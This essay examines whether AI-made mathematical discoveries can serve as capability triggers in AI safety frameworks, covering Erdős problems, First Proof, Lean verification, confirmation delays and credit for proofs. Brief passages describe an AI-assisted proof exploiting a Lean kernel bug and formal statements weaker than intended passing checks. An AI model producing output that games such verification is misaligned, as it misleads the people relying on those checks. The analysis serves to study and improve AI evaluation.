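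The repeated attempts also show how much the choice of problem matters. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. It failed on the other 63, even though Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 of them. A company that had named one of these 68 problems as its trigger might have seen it met in every attempt, some attempts or none, and nobody could have predicted which.

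A list of problems depends less on luck than a single named problem. If a model has a 3% chance of solving each problem and the outcomes are independent, it has an 87% chance of solving at least one of 68. But independence is doubtful, because seven of Bloom's problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and Adamczewski and Bloom accept that one new insight might settle all seven.

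Even counting solutions can be complicated. An earlier AI system worked through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Some of the nine were parts or variants of the same problem, so they covered seven problems, and the system unambiguously resolved four of those. A framework that required "five solved problems" would need a rule for which of these results to count.

### First Proof

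In First Proof, a group of mathematicians contributed problems that they had solved in their own research but whose proofs they had never published. The problems were new to the models, but the organisers knew that each had a fairly short solution.

In the first round, in early 2026, the organisers posted ten problems online and gave everyone a week to solve them. AI systems collectively solved at least six, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that the company had tried an internal model on all ten. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models. The organisers found some proofs almost impossible to check, and they often couldn't tell how much mathematicians had helped the AI systems.

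For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Two or three referees from a group of thirty experts graded each of the 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The best system got six or seven problems "basically right", according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, so the other three together added at most one. Referees also judged novelty and the accuracy of citations, which a proof checker cannot do.

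This design suits a company that wants to rule out an ability. Failure on a problem that has a short proof is evidence about the model's ability, whereas an open problem may have no solution of the required kind. But the design takes a lot of labour. The second round needed roughly 80 to 120 referee reports, and the organisers would need a similar number for every new group of models. Passing is also weaker evidence of ability than solving a famous conjecture, because contributors working alone or in small teams had already found each proof.

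### From discovery to danger

None of these exercises tests whether a model is dangerous. To conclude that a model that proved a theorem has reached a threshold for automated AI research or weapons, a company has to assume that the result required original research ability, that this ability carries over to AI research or to science that matters for weapons, and that it can be used at scale, in many copies and at a bearable cost. If any of these assumptions is false, a model could make famous discoveries and still be well short of the threshold.

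### Did the result need new ideas?

OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is good evidence that an AI can supply a new idea. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which every variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that any value of one is compatible with exactly one value of the other. The conjecture is that, when there are enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some solution satisfies almost all the constraints from puzzles where no solution satisfies more than a small fraction of them. This means that an efficient way to distinguish them would also give efficient solutions to a vast class of problems that have no known efficient solution. It follows that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard.

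Researchers often prove such results by taking a problem known to be hard and encoding its solutions so that someone can check them by reading only a few positions of the code. Attempts to prove the conjecture with two standard codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, had stalled. Aaronson (2026) explains in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that the AI discovered a new code, based on trees, that avoids the limitations of both. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the construction completely new. Aaronson reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that she has since studied the proof closely with Khot and other specialists.

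This goes beyond what experts had seen three months earlier. In July, Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had applied known techniques. Bloom compared them to filling gaps in territory mathematicians had already mapped, and asked whether AI could push the border outwards. Dan Romik, another member of Epoch AI's editorial board, expected that for at least a year any AI breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. In the October release, only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, and one of the major proofs was 199 pages long.

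That proof concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the important zeros on a single line, at ½. OpenAI's model showed that none lies beyond ⅞. Mathematicians had previously been unable to exclude any strip of fixed width. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a person who did this would win an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Leech and colleagues rated the proof's significance as unprecedented but were much less sure of its originality. The paper presenting the proof includes a new technical tool but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

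A result's importance and its originality can therefore differ, and a trigger that fires on "a major open problem" detects importance. The search for elliptic curves of high rank is a further example. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how many independent solutions it has in whole numbers and fractions. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody has yet determined whether ranks have a limit.

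Finding elliptic curves of large rank is also one of Epoch AI's open problems, and Epoch AI marks a problem that asks for a new record as solved as soon as someone beats the initial record. Under a trigger that used this rule, raising the record rank by three would count as a discovery. Litt warned of this when he helped choose the problems. He thought one could judge only in retrospect whether a model had done something new or had "just" scaled up existing ideas or computing power.

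Having a model solve the same problem several times is a rough way to check whether its solution is original, without waiting for experts to absorb the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that Astra's six disproofs of one Erdős conjecture used three distinct arguments. Its four proofs of another conjecture also used three. A model that had found one trick by luck, or reproduced an argument from an obscure paper, would be less likely to reach the same answer in several ways.

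### Does the ability carry over?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, thinks we can learn a lot about AI research from AI's success in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

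Patel argues from the speed of progress across a whole field, which is better evidence than any single theorem, but still assumes that the same will happen where answers are harder to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. Mathematics is about as verifiable as research gets, since a computer can check a complete formal proof. AI research falls between verifiable and open-ended work, because experiments give measurable results but someone has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean.

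Mathematicians make a similar distinction. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls that one of his best theorems was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the concepts to express it. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. A model could settle every conjecture on their list and still need a person to choose its problems.

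*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of that missing skill in AI research. On eight open-ended research tasks, the model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions, but the same coding agent always runs the experiments, which separates judgement from programming. The researchers recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so on that trend, they matched the best experts about three and a half months before Opus 5.5.

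That result is evidence against a simple version of the chasm, because choosing experiments is open-ended and the model did it better than experts. But the test had only eight tasks, and somebody else had already decided what the model should investigate. It also left out much of what a research team does, including writing and maintaining the code.

OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems in October 2026. That month, its agents completed without help only an estimated 46% of the everyday tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

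The Remote Labor Index covers a broader range of work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often an AI's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 could beat experts at choosing AI experiments, and Astra had almost saturated the hardest level of the original FrontierMath, but both still fell short on about four out of five freelance projects.

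The rates of improvement can be compared by how long the odds of success took to double.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% | 97.6% | About 6 weeks |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% | About 11 weeks |
| OpenAI's research tasks (two to four hours) | 23% | 46% | About 20 weeks |

Progress was fastest in mathematics, which fits the distinction between verifiable and open-ended work. The figure for OpenAI's tasks probably understates progress, because researchers are likely to hand over harder work as the agents improve. AI is improving quickly at all three kinds of work. A mathematical milestone may be most useful as a leading indicator, since it can show that an ability has appeared in the most favourable field, but not when the others will catch up.

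How strongly solving an open problem indicates weapons capability depends on the field. Mathematics has an obvious connection with cryptography, which protects data and communications. According to Willison, Anthropic found cryptographic weaknesses with Claude Mythos Preview in the summer of 2026, spending about $100,000 on the model's output. In a joint statement that December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their recent findings posed no immediate threat to the public, but that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. Proving a theorem is much weaker evidence that a model could help develop biological weapons, because much of the difficulty there lies in laboratory work that no proof checker can assess.

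### Can the ability be used at scale?

The October release suggests that many discoveries are now cheap. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that a single prompt to a single agent produced most of the results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing power per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to $100 to $1,000.

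If failed attempts used about as much computing power as successful ones, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million on the 4,000 problems, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each of the roughly 234 full solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom's figures for Astra imply about $10,000 per solution in their official run. These sums are small for a company or a government, and even a modest research group could afford a few solutions.

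The most famous results may have required far more computing. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its work on the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, and used 10,000 agents. Its result on the Riemann zeta function did not come from the standard procedure either, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that it needed much more than three hours of computing. A framework that named only the most prestigious problems would therefore test what a company can do with exceptional effort, while the danger may come from what it can do cheaply thousands of times.

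Even if AI makes mathematics cheap to produce, AI research could remain expensive because it also needs computing power for experiments. Ten thousand copies of an AI researcher would have to share the same chips. TasteVal is useful because it measures how much a model learns from experiments run with limited computing power.

### How much should one result change the estimate?

This example uses invented figures to quantify these doubts. Suppose a company initially gives a model a 10% chance of being over the AI research threshold, then sets it an open problem. The model has a 90% chance of solving the problem if it is over the threshold, and a 30% chance if it isn't, because the solution might need only known techniques or an ability that does not carry over to AI research.

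Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be over the threshold, and 90 of those would solve the problem. Of the other 900, 270 would also solve it. A model that solved the problem would therefore have a 25% chance of being over the threshold (90 in 360), while a model that failed would have a 1.6% chance (10 in 640).

Failure is so informative here because every model has tried the problem. Suppose instead that developers give it to only one model in five, chosen regardless of ability, and that outsiders hear only about successes. A model over the threshold then has an 18% chance of producing a result (a fifth of 90%), and one below it has a 6% chance. Hearing of no result therefore only slightly lowers the estimated probability that a model is over the threshold.

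| Observation | Chance if over the threshold | Chance if not over it | Revised estimate (from 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model is set the problem, and this one solves it | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Every model is set the problem, and this one fails | 10% | 70% | 1.6% |
| One model in five is set the problem, and no result appears | 82% | 94% | 8.8% |

If a result appears, the estimate rises to 25% in either case, because the chance of being set the problem affects both kinds of model equally. Recording attempts therefore helps mainly with ruling out an ability, for which discoveries are otherwise the weakest evidence. First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős record attempts, but a company's announcement of its successes does not.

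The 30% figure is the most debatable. If specialists agreed that a solution contained a new idea of the kind AI research needs, the company might put the chance of success for a model below the threshold at 5%, and a solution would raise the estimate to 67%. For a record that a model could break with a known technique and enough computing power, 60% might be fairer, and success would raise the estimate to only 14%. The Unique Games proof is closer to the first case and the elliptic-curve records are closer to the second, though a simple tally would count each as one discovery.

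A second success can add as much as the first only if it is independent. Two independent results at the original 30% would bring the estimate to 50%, while two problems about Sidon sets solved with the same insight would leave it at 25%.

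## How long does it take to confirm a discovery?

Before a company acts on a model's ability to make a discovery, someone has to give the model a suitable problem, and the model has to solve it. The company then has to announce the result, at least internally, and specialists have to confirm that it is correct and that nobody has already published it. Finally, the company has to decide what the result means for its threshold.

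The delay between a model becoming capable of a discovery and a developer using it to make one is the hardest to see. OpenAI began working on the Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and announced a proof a week later. Writing and checking the proof in Lean took a further 17 hours, The Rundown AI reported. These dates show how fast the search went once it had started, but not how long OpenAI had already had a model that could have succeeded.

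A company running a benchmark skips most of these stages. It can start testing as soon as a model exists, a program compares the answers with known ones, and nobody has to search the literature because the answers need not be new. The run takes a few days, and then the company only has to make its decision. But this speed depends on a correct answer key, and Epoch AI did not report until May 2026 that about a third of FrontierMath's problems appeared to have fatal errors.

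### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematicians used to confirm a proof only by reading it, which could take years. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the original, three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in fewer than 70 pages. Several groups then worked to fill in the details, and two mathematicians needed a book of more than 500 pages to do so. In 2026 a team of mathematicians and AI agents turned the book's proof into a formal proof. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports that most of the work took half a month.

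*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. In Lean, the user writes the definitions and the theorem statement as code, then supplies the proof. A program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

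The kernel does not check whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious Lean version of this statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false version. Making the statement weaker than intended is more serious, because an easier proof would then pass.

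A short formal statement is easy to inspect, but some formal statements are very long. Mathlib, Lean's main library of expert-reviewed mathematics, still lacks many of the definitions that advanced conjectures need. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 additional lines of code. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

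The axioms also need checking. An author can skip a step by writing "sorry" in its place, and Lean then treats the missing step as an axiom. Users can find such gaps by listing the axioms a theorem depends on, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises accepting only the three standard ones. It also advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs like code from an attacker, which might exploit bugs in Lean itself. For such proofs it recommends Comparator, a tool that builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves the exact statement a trusted person wrote separately.

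An AI-assisted proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel in July 2026. On the 25th, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving or tripling whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later another researcher reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). An independent kernel had also accepted the proof, because the copy used was a week old and had a different bug. Lean now comes with four additional kernels and a command that runs them all, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). One of these kernels has a formal proof of its own consistency. A false proof would now have to get past several independent programs at once.

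A paper may also come with Lean code that covers only part of it. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and Xena counted about 38 cases, or 13%, in which the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a company that counted every paper with Lean code as a confirmed discovery would have overcounted.

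A formal proof may follow a different argument from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, and that a successful Lean check therefore does not necessarily support the written proof. This matters less for a trigger than for a journal, because if the formal statement is right, the model has still proved the theorem by some route. It matters more when a company wants to know whether the proof contained a new idea, since experts may be studying a written argument that no computer has checked.

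### The four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and mathematicians define a four-dimensional sphere in a similar way. Two spaces are topologically the same if their points can be matched continuously in both directions. They are smoothly the same if some such matching also has no kinks or infinitely steep places in either direction. For example, the function y = x³ matches the number line with itself continuously in both directions, but its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that any smooth space topologically the same as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same. A single "exotic" sphere, which is topologically but not smoothly the same, is enough to disprove the conjecture, but proving that a sphere is exotic requires ruling out every possible smooth matching.

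OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture came in six papers dated 4 December 2026. It added the papers and a Lean proof to its public repository early the next day. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026), OpenAI had not run the Lean and Comparator checks when it added the files. By that evening, GeekRadar had cited a public build in which Lean accepted the central theorem, using only the standard axioms and with no skipped steps.

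The statement was easy to inspect because it closely follows one in Mathlib. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) confirmed this on 5 December by reading the relevant file. The auditors also scanned all 327,902 lines of the Lean code and found no skipped steps or extra axioms in the proof. They had not yet compiled the code or examined every definition inside the proof. A mistake in a definition that appears only inside a proof cannot make the theorem false, so the unexamined definitions are a smaller concern. Reviewers do have to understand the definitions in the statement, but most of those are standard.

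Lean checked less than the six papers contain. The formal theorem establishes that an exotic sphere exists, but not that there are infinitely many, a further result in the papers. Its proof also takes a different route from the lead paper, which distinguishes the spheres using Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, welcomed the lead paper because it uses methods Morrison had helped to develop, but noted that this route had no Lean proof yet. A trigger based only on whether the conjecture was settled could have been met within a day. If the company also wanted to know how original the lead paper was, it would have had to wait for topologists to read it.

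### Yang–Mills

Yang–Mills theory underlies the modern description of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have long used its quantum version without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof of this for the pure form of the theory, which describes the carriers of the force without the matter they act on. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half is to prove the "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

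OpenAI gave the proof to an outside committee of "shepherds" instead of publishing it itself. The committee was to understand, verify and explain the proof, check which earlier work it drew on, and decide how to release it, according to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026). David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired the committee, and the other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

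The committee spent its time checking what the theorem meant. Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in a 3 November statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were comparing the definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that they hoped to release the Lean proof the following week. By 25 November they had accepted the result, but they had found the formal theorem initially "a bit too weak" to show that the theory OpenAI's model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote their own, stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

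An automatic trigger would therefore have fired on 26 October for a theorem that did not yet establish what OpenAI had announced. The trigger would have turned out to be right, but nobody could have known that from the Lean check. The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction relies on, a fault Lean cannot detect.

Critics objected to the committee withholding the material during the review. The committee replied that its experience supported a short, fixed delay, but conceded that the physics community should set such a policy, rather than the group that applies it. On 25 November, the committee released everything else it had received from OpenAI, marked as unassessed. After 30 days, five eminent specialists had dealt with only the first submission.

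Confirming a proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. He had developed it with Claude, and how much of it was Claude's own work is a separate question. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib confirmed both the statement and the proof on 21 November, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). They could do this quickly because Mathlib already had a vetted version of the statement. The length of a proof hardly matters once a computer can check it, but experts still need weeks to check a statement that requires new definitions.

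AI could shorten that stage too. Two days later, Anthropic released a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. It acknowledged in its paper that the match between the formal and informal statements "was judged only by AI readers". Checking by AI is fast, but a company that relied on it would be using one AI system's judgement as evidence about another's abilities, or even its own.

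Official recognition is much slower. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, requires a solution to be broadly accepted as well as correct, and its rules set a minimum of two years between publication and an award. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued two weeks after the Riemann announcement, defends the "unhurried nature" of the process. That pace suits a prize for human understanding, but the award would come too late to be useful as a trigger.

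### Is the result new?

Confirming a discovery requires checking that the result is new as well as correct. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an executive at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, replied that the model had found solutions that had already been published. He called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Live in the Future, and Weil deleted it.

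The mistake came from the word "open", which on Bloom's site meant that he personally knew of no solution. About 380 of the site's roughly 1,000 problems were solved by September 2025, according to The Decoder. That left more than 600 for which somebody might have overlooked a published solution. Checking the solutions in Lean would not have exposed the mistake, because they could all have been correct without being new. GPT-5 had shown that it could search the literature well, which is useful but different from solving open problems.

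OpenAI prepared more carefully for its unit-distance result. By the time it announced the result on 20 May 2026, outside mathematicians, including Bloom, had written a companion paper. The result was new, but Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quoted the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood as saying that "there were very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited".

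Checking whether a discovery is new has no natural end, because one earlier paper can refute the claim but failing to find one proves little, especially if the earlier work uses different terms or appeared in an obscure journal. In the Erdős case, the error came to light within days because an expert on those exact problems was paying attention. A company could set a period for objections and treat the result as new if none arrived, but fewer people would check a result on a less famous problem.

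### Discoveries that need a laboratory

Discoveries outside mathematics often can't be confirmed with a tool like Lean. In the same week as the Riemann proof, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page theory of quantum gravity that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. A computer could check the theory's mathematics, but not whether it describes gravity correctly. Two days after he posted it, VentureBeat described the theory as unverified and contested.

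In experimental science, researchers also have to establish what happened in the laboratory. A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. In November 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, with AI choosing recipes and interpreting the results. Chemists raised doubts within days. In March 2024 a group including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop published a detailed rebuttal in *PRX Energy*, concluding that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

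The critics identified two main problems. The software that identified compounds from their X-ray patterns was unreliable, and the predictions had ignored disorder, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. As a result, A-Lab's developers had mistaken some known, disordered materials for new, ordered ones. Correcting the published record took more than three months, even though the critics could use data the developers had already released.

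Medical discoveries take years to confirm. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a drug against that target, now called rentosertib. The table lists the stages that followed.

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Company names the drug candidate | February 2021 |
| First trial in healthy volunteers begins | Early 2022 |
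| Trial in patients begins | 2023 |
| Company announces the first results in patients | November 2024 |
| *Nature Medicine* publishes them | June 2025 |

The patient trial included 71 people and lasted 12 weeks. At the highest dose, patients' lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres, compared with a fall of 20 millilitres on placebo. The results were encouraging, but the trial was too small to show that the drug works. They came more than four years after the AI work was finished, when the AI systems used were already several generations old.

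An experiment on cells might already show the skill relevant to a biological risk trigger, so confirmation would not have to wait for patients to recover. But someone still has to grow the cells and repeat the experiment, and a more capable model cannot make the cells grow much faster.

### What does a delay cost?

While specialists check one model's discovery, the company is developing the next model. If a measure of ability doubles at a steady rate, the growth during the check is

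growth = 2^(length of the check ÷ doubling time)

A 60-day check with a doubling time of 105 days gives 2^(60/105), or about 1.5 times.

The right doubling time is uncertain. METR first estimated in 2025 that its time horizon had doubled about every seven months (210 days) on average since 2019. The time horizon has since become too saturated to measure the current pace reliably. Progress at twice that rate would give a doubling time of 105 days. The TasteVal measure of how well models choose AI experiments has been doubling about every three months (90 days).

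| Length of the check | Doubling every 210 days | Doubling every 105 days | Doubling every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (Riemann hypothesis) | 1.00 times | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |
| 30 days (Yang–Mills) | 1.10 times | 1.22 times | 1.26 times |
| 60 days | 1.22 times | 1.49 times | 1.59 times |
| 100 days (roughly the A-Lab rebuttal) | 1.39 times | 1.94 times | 2.16 times |
| Two years (Clay Institute's minimum) | 11 times | 124 times | 276 times |

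At any of these rates, models improve almost not at all during a one-day check, and their improvement over a 30-day check is smaller than most errors in measuring ability. After 100 days, the newest model may be twice as capable as the one that made the discovery. The two-year row is only an illustration, since nobody can be confident that a trend will continue that long. Progress also comes in steps, so a much stronger model might or might not arrive during a 60-day check.

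The table leaves out the time before the announcement. If a model could have made a discovery 90 days before anyone gave it the problem, confirming the result in one day would still leave a long delay. At a doubling time of 105 days, ability would have grown by a factor of 1.8 in those 90 days. A company can reduce this delay by giving every new model the same list of open problems, as Epoch AI does.

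If capability doubles every 105 days and confirming a result takes 60 days, a company would have to set its trigger at about two-thirds of the level it is worried about to offset the delay. This is simple for a numerical score, but nobody knows how to set an equivalent earlier trigger for a milestone such as proving the Riemann hypothesis.

### Acting on an unconfirmed claim

A trigger could also fire provisionally as soon as someone makes a credible claim, and the company could lift its extra safeguards if the claim turned out to be wrong. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the claim is to be right. Let p be that probability, L the expected loss from waiting when the claim is right, and C the cost of unnecessary safeguards when it is wrong. Acting at once is better if

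p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

If waiting to act on a true claim would do four times as much harm as acting on a false one, the company should act on any claim with more than a 20% chance of being right. A Lean proof of a statement already in Mathlib would easily pass that threshold, and so would the Yang–Mills proof, despite its weak first statement. An executive's social media post might not. But even if the Erdős post had set off a provisional trigger, the false alarm would have lasted only a few days.

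The reply works best for safeguards that a company can apply quickly and reverse cheaply, such as further testing, limits on access or closer monitoring. Halting development costs far more, so C is larger and the company would need to be more confident in the claim. A provisional trigger also doesn't cover the period before anyone makes a claim, or results the company keeps to itself.

The number of claims may be a bigger problem than their accuracy. If a company makes ten qualifying claims a year and each takes 30 days to check, provisional safeguards could be in force for 300 days of the year. OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in a single month. At that rate, a trigger that responded to every claim would in effect make the stronger safeguards permanent. A provisional trigger can work only if the discoveries that set it off are rare, and in 2026 a rare kind of result could become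 common between spring and autumn.

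## How much of a discovery is the AI's own work?

A Lean check can show that a theorem is true, but not who proved it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after Levent Alpöge released it, called it "Alpöge's proof" and congratulated him. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who wrote one of the programs that checked the proof, calls it "AI-written". Both descriptions are fair, because Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude.

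A company that wants to use the proof as evidence has to be more exact about how much of the work the model did. Anthropic's replacement test and Google DeepMind's automation level both concern whether models could do the work of human researchers. If a model found a proof only because a number theorist steered it, the proof does not show that the model could replace the number theorist.

The division of credit between humans and AI matters much less for Anthropic's acceleration test than for its replacement test. If a mathematician and a model together prove in months a conjecture that had been open since 1859, research has sped up, regardless of who had the decisive idea. A joint discovery in AI research could therefore count fully towards the acceleration test while providing little evidence about replacement.

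Benchmarks fix the division of work between people and the AI in advance. People write the questions, and testers choose the tools, the budget and the number of attempts. Every model gets the same help, so a difference in scores reflects a difference between models. FrontierMath Erdős uses the same approach for open problems.

### What people contribute

Even choosing the problem can be a large contribution. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI wrote that rumours had inspired it to take up the open Millennium Prize problems. Scientific American reported a more specific allegation from the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, that OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes work after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. But a rumour can help even if it includes no mathematics, because a company that hears which of a hundred problems is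 ready to be solved can spend its whole budget on that one instead of dividing it among all of them.

People may also supply the strategy, sometimes years earlier and without knowing it, leaving the model with work that is difficult but doesn't require inventing one. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams working on fluids relied heavily on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. In Tao's (2026) description, a mathematician starts with a solution of the fluid equations and repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections, which the slower parts of the flow amplify exponentially. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used this method on similar equations, but only with an external force that was not perfectly smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster, with significant help from AI, extended it to smooth forces.

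Someone also has to pick out the right answers. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe running an AI agent called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems. Experts graded 200 of its candidate solutions and found 137 fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but missed the point of the problem. That left 13, and for eight of those the literature already contained a solution. Readers who saw only the successes would not know that experts had rejected about 14 answers for each one they kept. In mathematics, a proof assistant can do much of this sorting.

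Correcting and writing up an idea can take longer than finding it. Alpöge and Buckmaster spent weeks reworking their arguments into an acceptable form, according to Tao. But sometimes the person named on a proof contributed less than readers might assume. Ben Green of Oxford obtained an elegant simplification of OpenAI's proof about Landau-Siegel zeros by talking to the company's Astra model. He published it and told readers that "no human originality is claimed", Quanta Magazine reported.

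Companies don't always disclose how much help an AI had with a discovery. In November 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a many-sided shape to another. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, noted that the company had not revealed how much computing time the model used, what it was asked to do, or how much researchers steered it.

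### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge works at Anthropic and had been preparing to work on the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. He says he chose the line of attack, which was to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. He also says he guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude repeatedly astonished him and was far ahead of him by the end.

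Claude helped adapt an argument by Sergei Stepanov to whole numbers for the proof. Stepanov used the argument in 1969 to give a new proof of a special case of a related theorem about equations over finite number systems. He built an auxiliary function with a repeated zero at each point he wanted to count. A function of limited degree can have only so many zeros, counting repeats, so there can't be too many points. Counting the repeats normally involves derivatives, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. One of Claude's suggestions was to chain the lifts, so that each serves as one repeat of a zero. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X, which means a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million.

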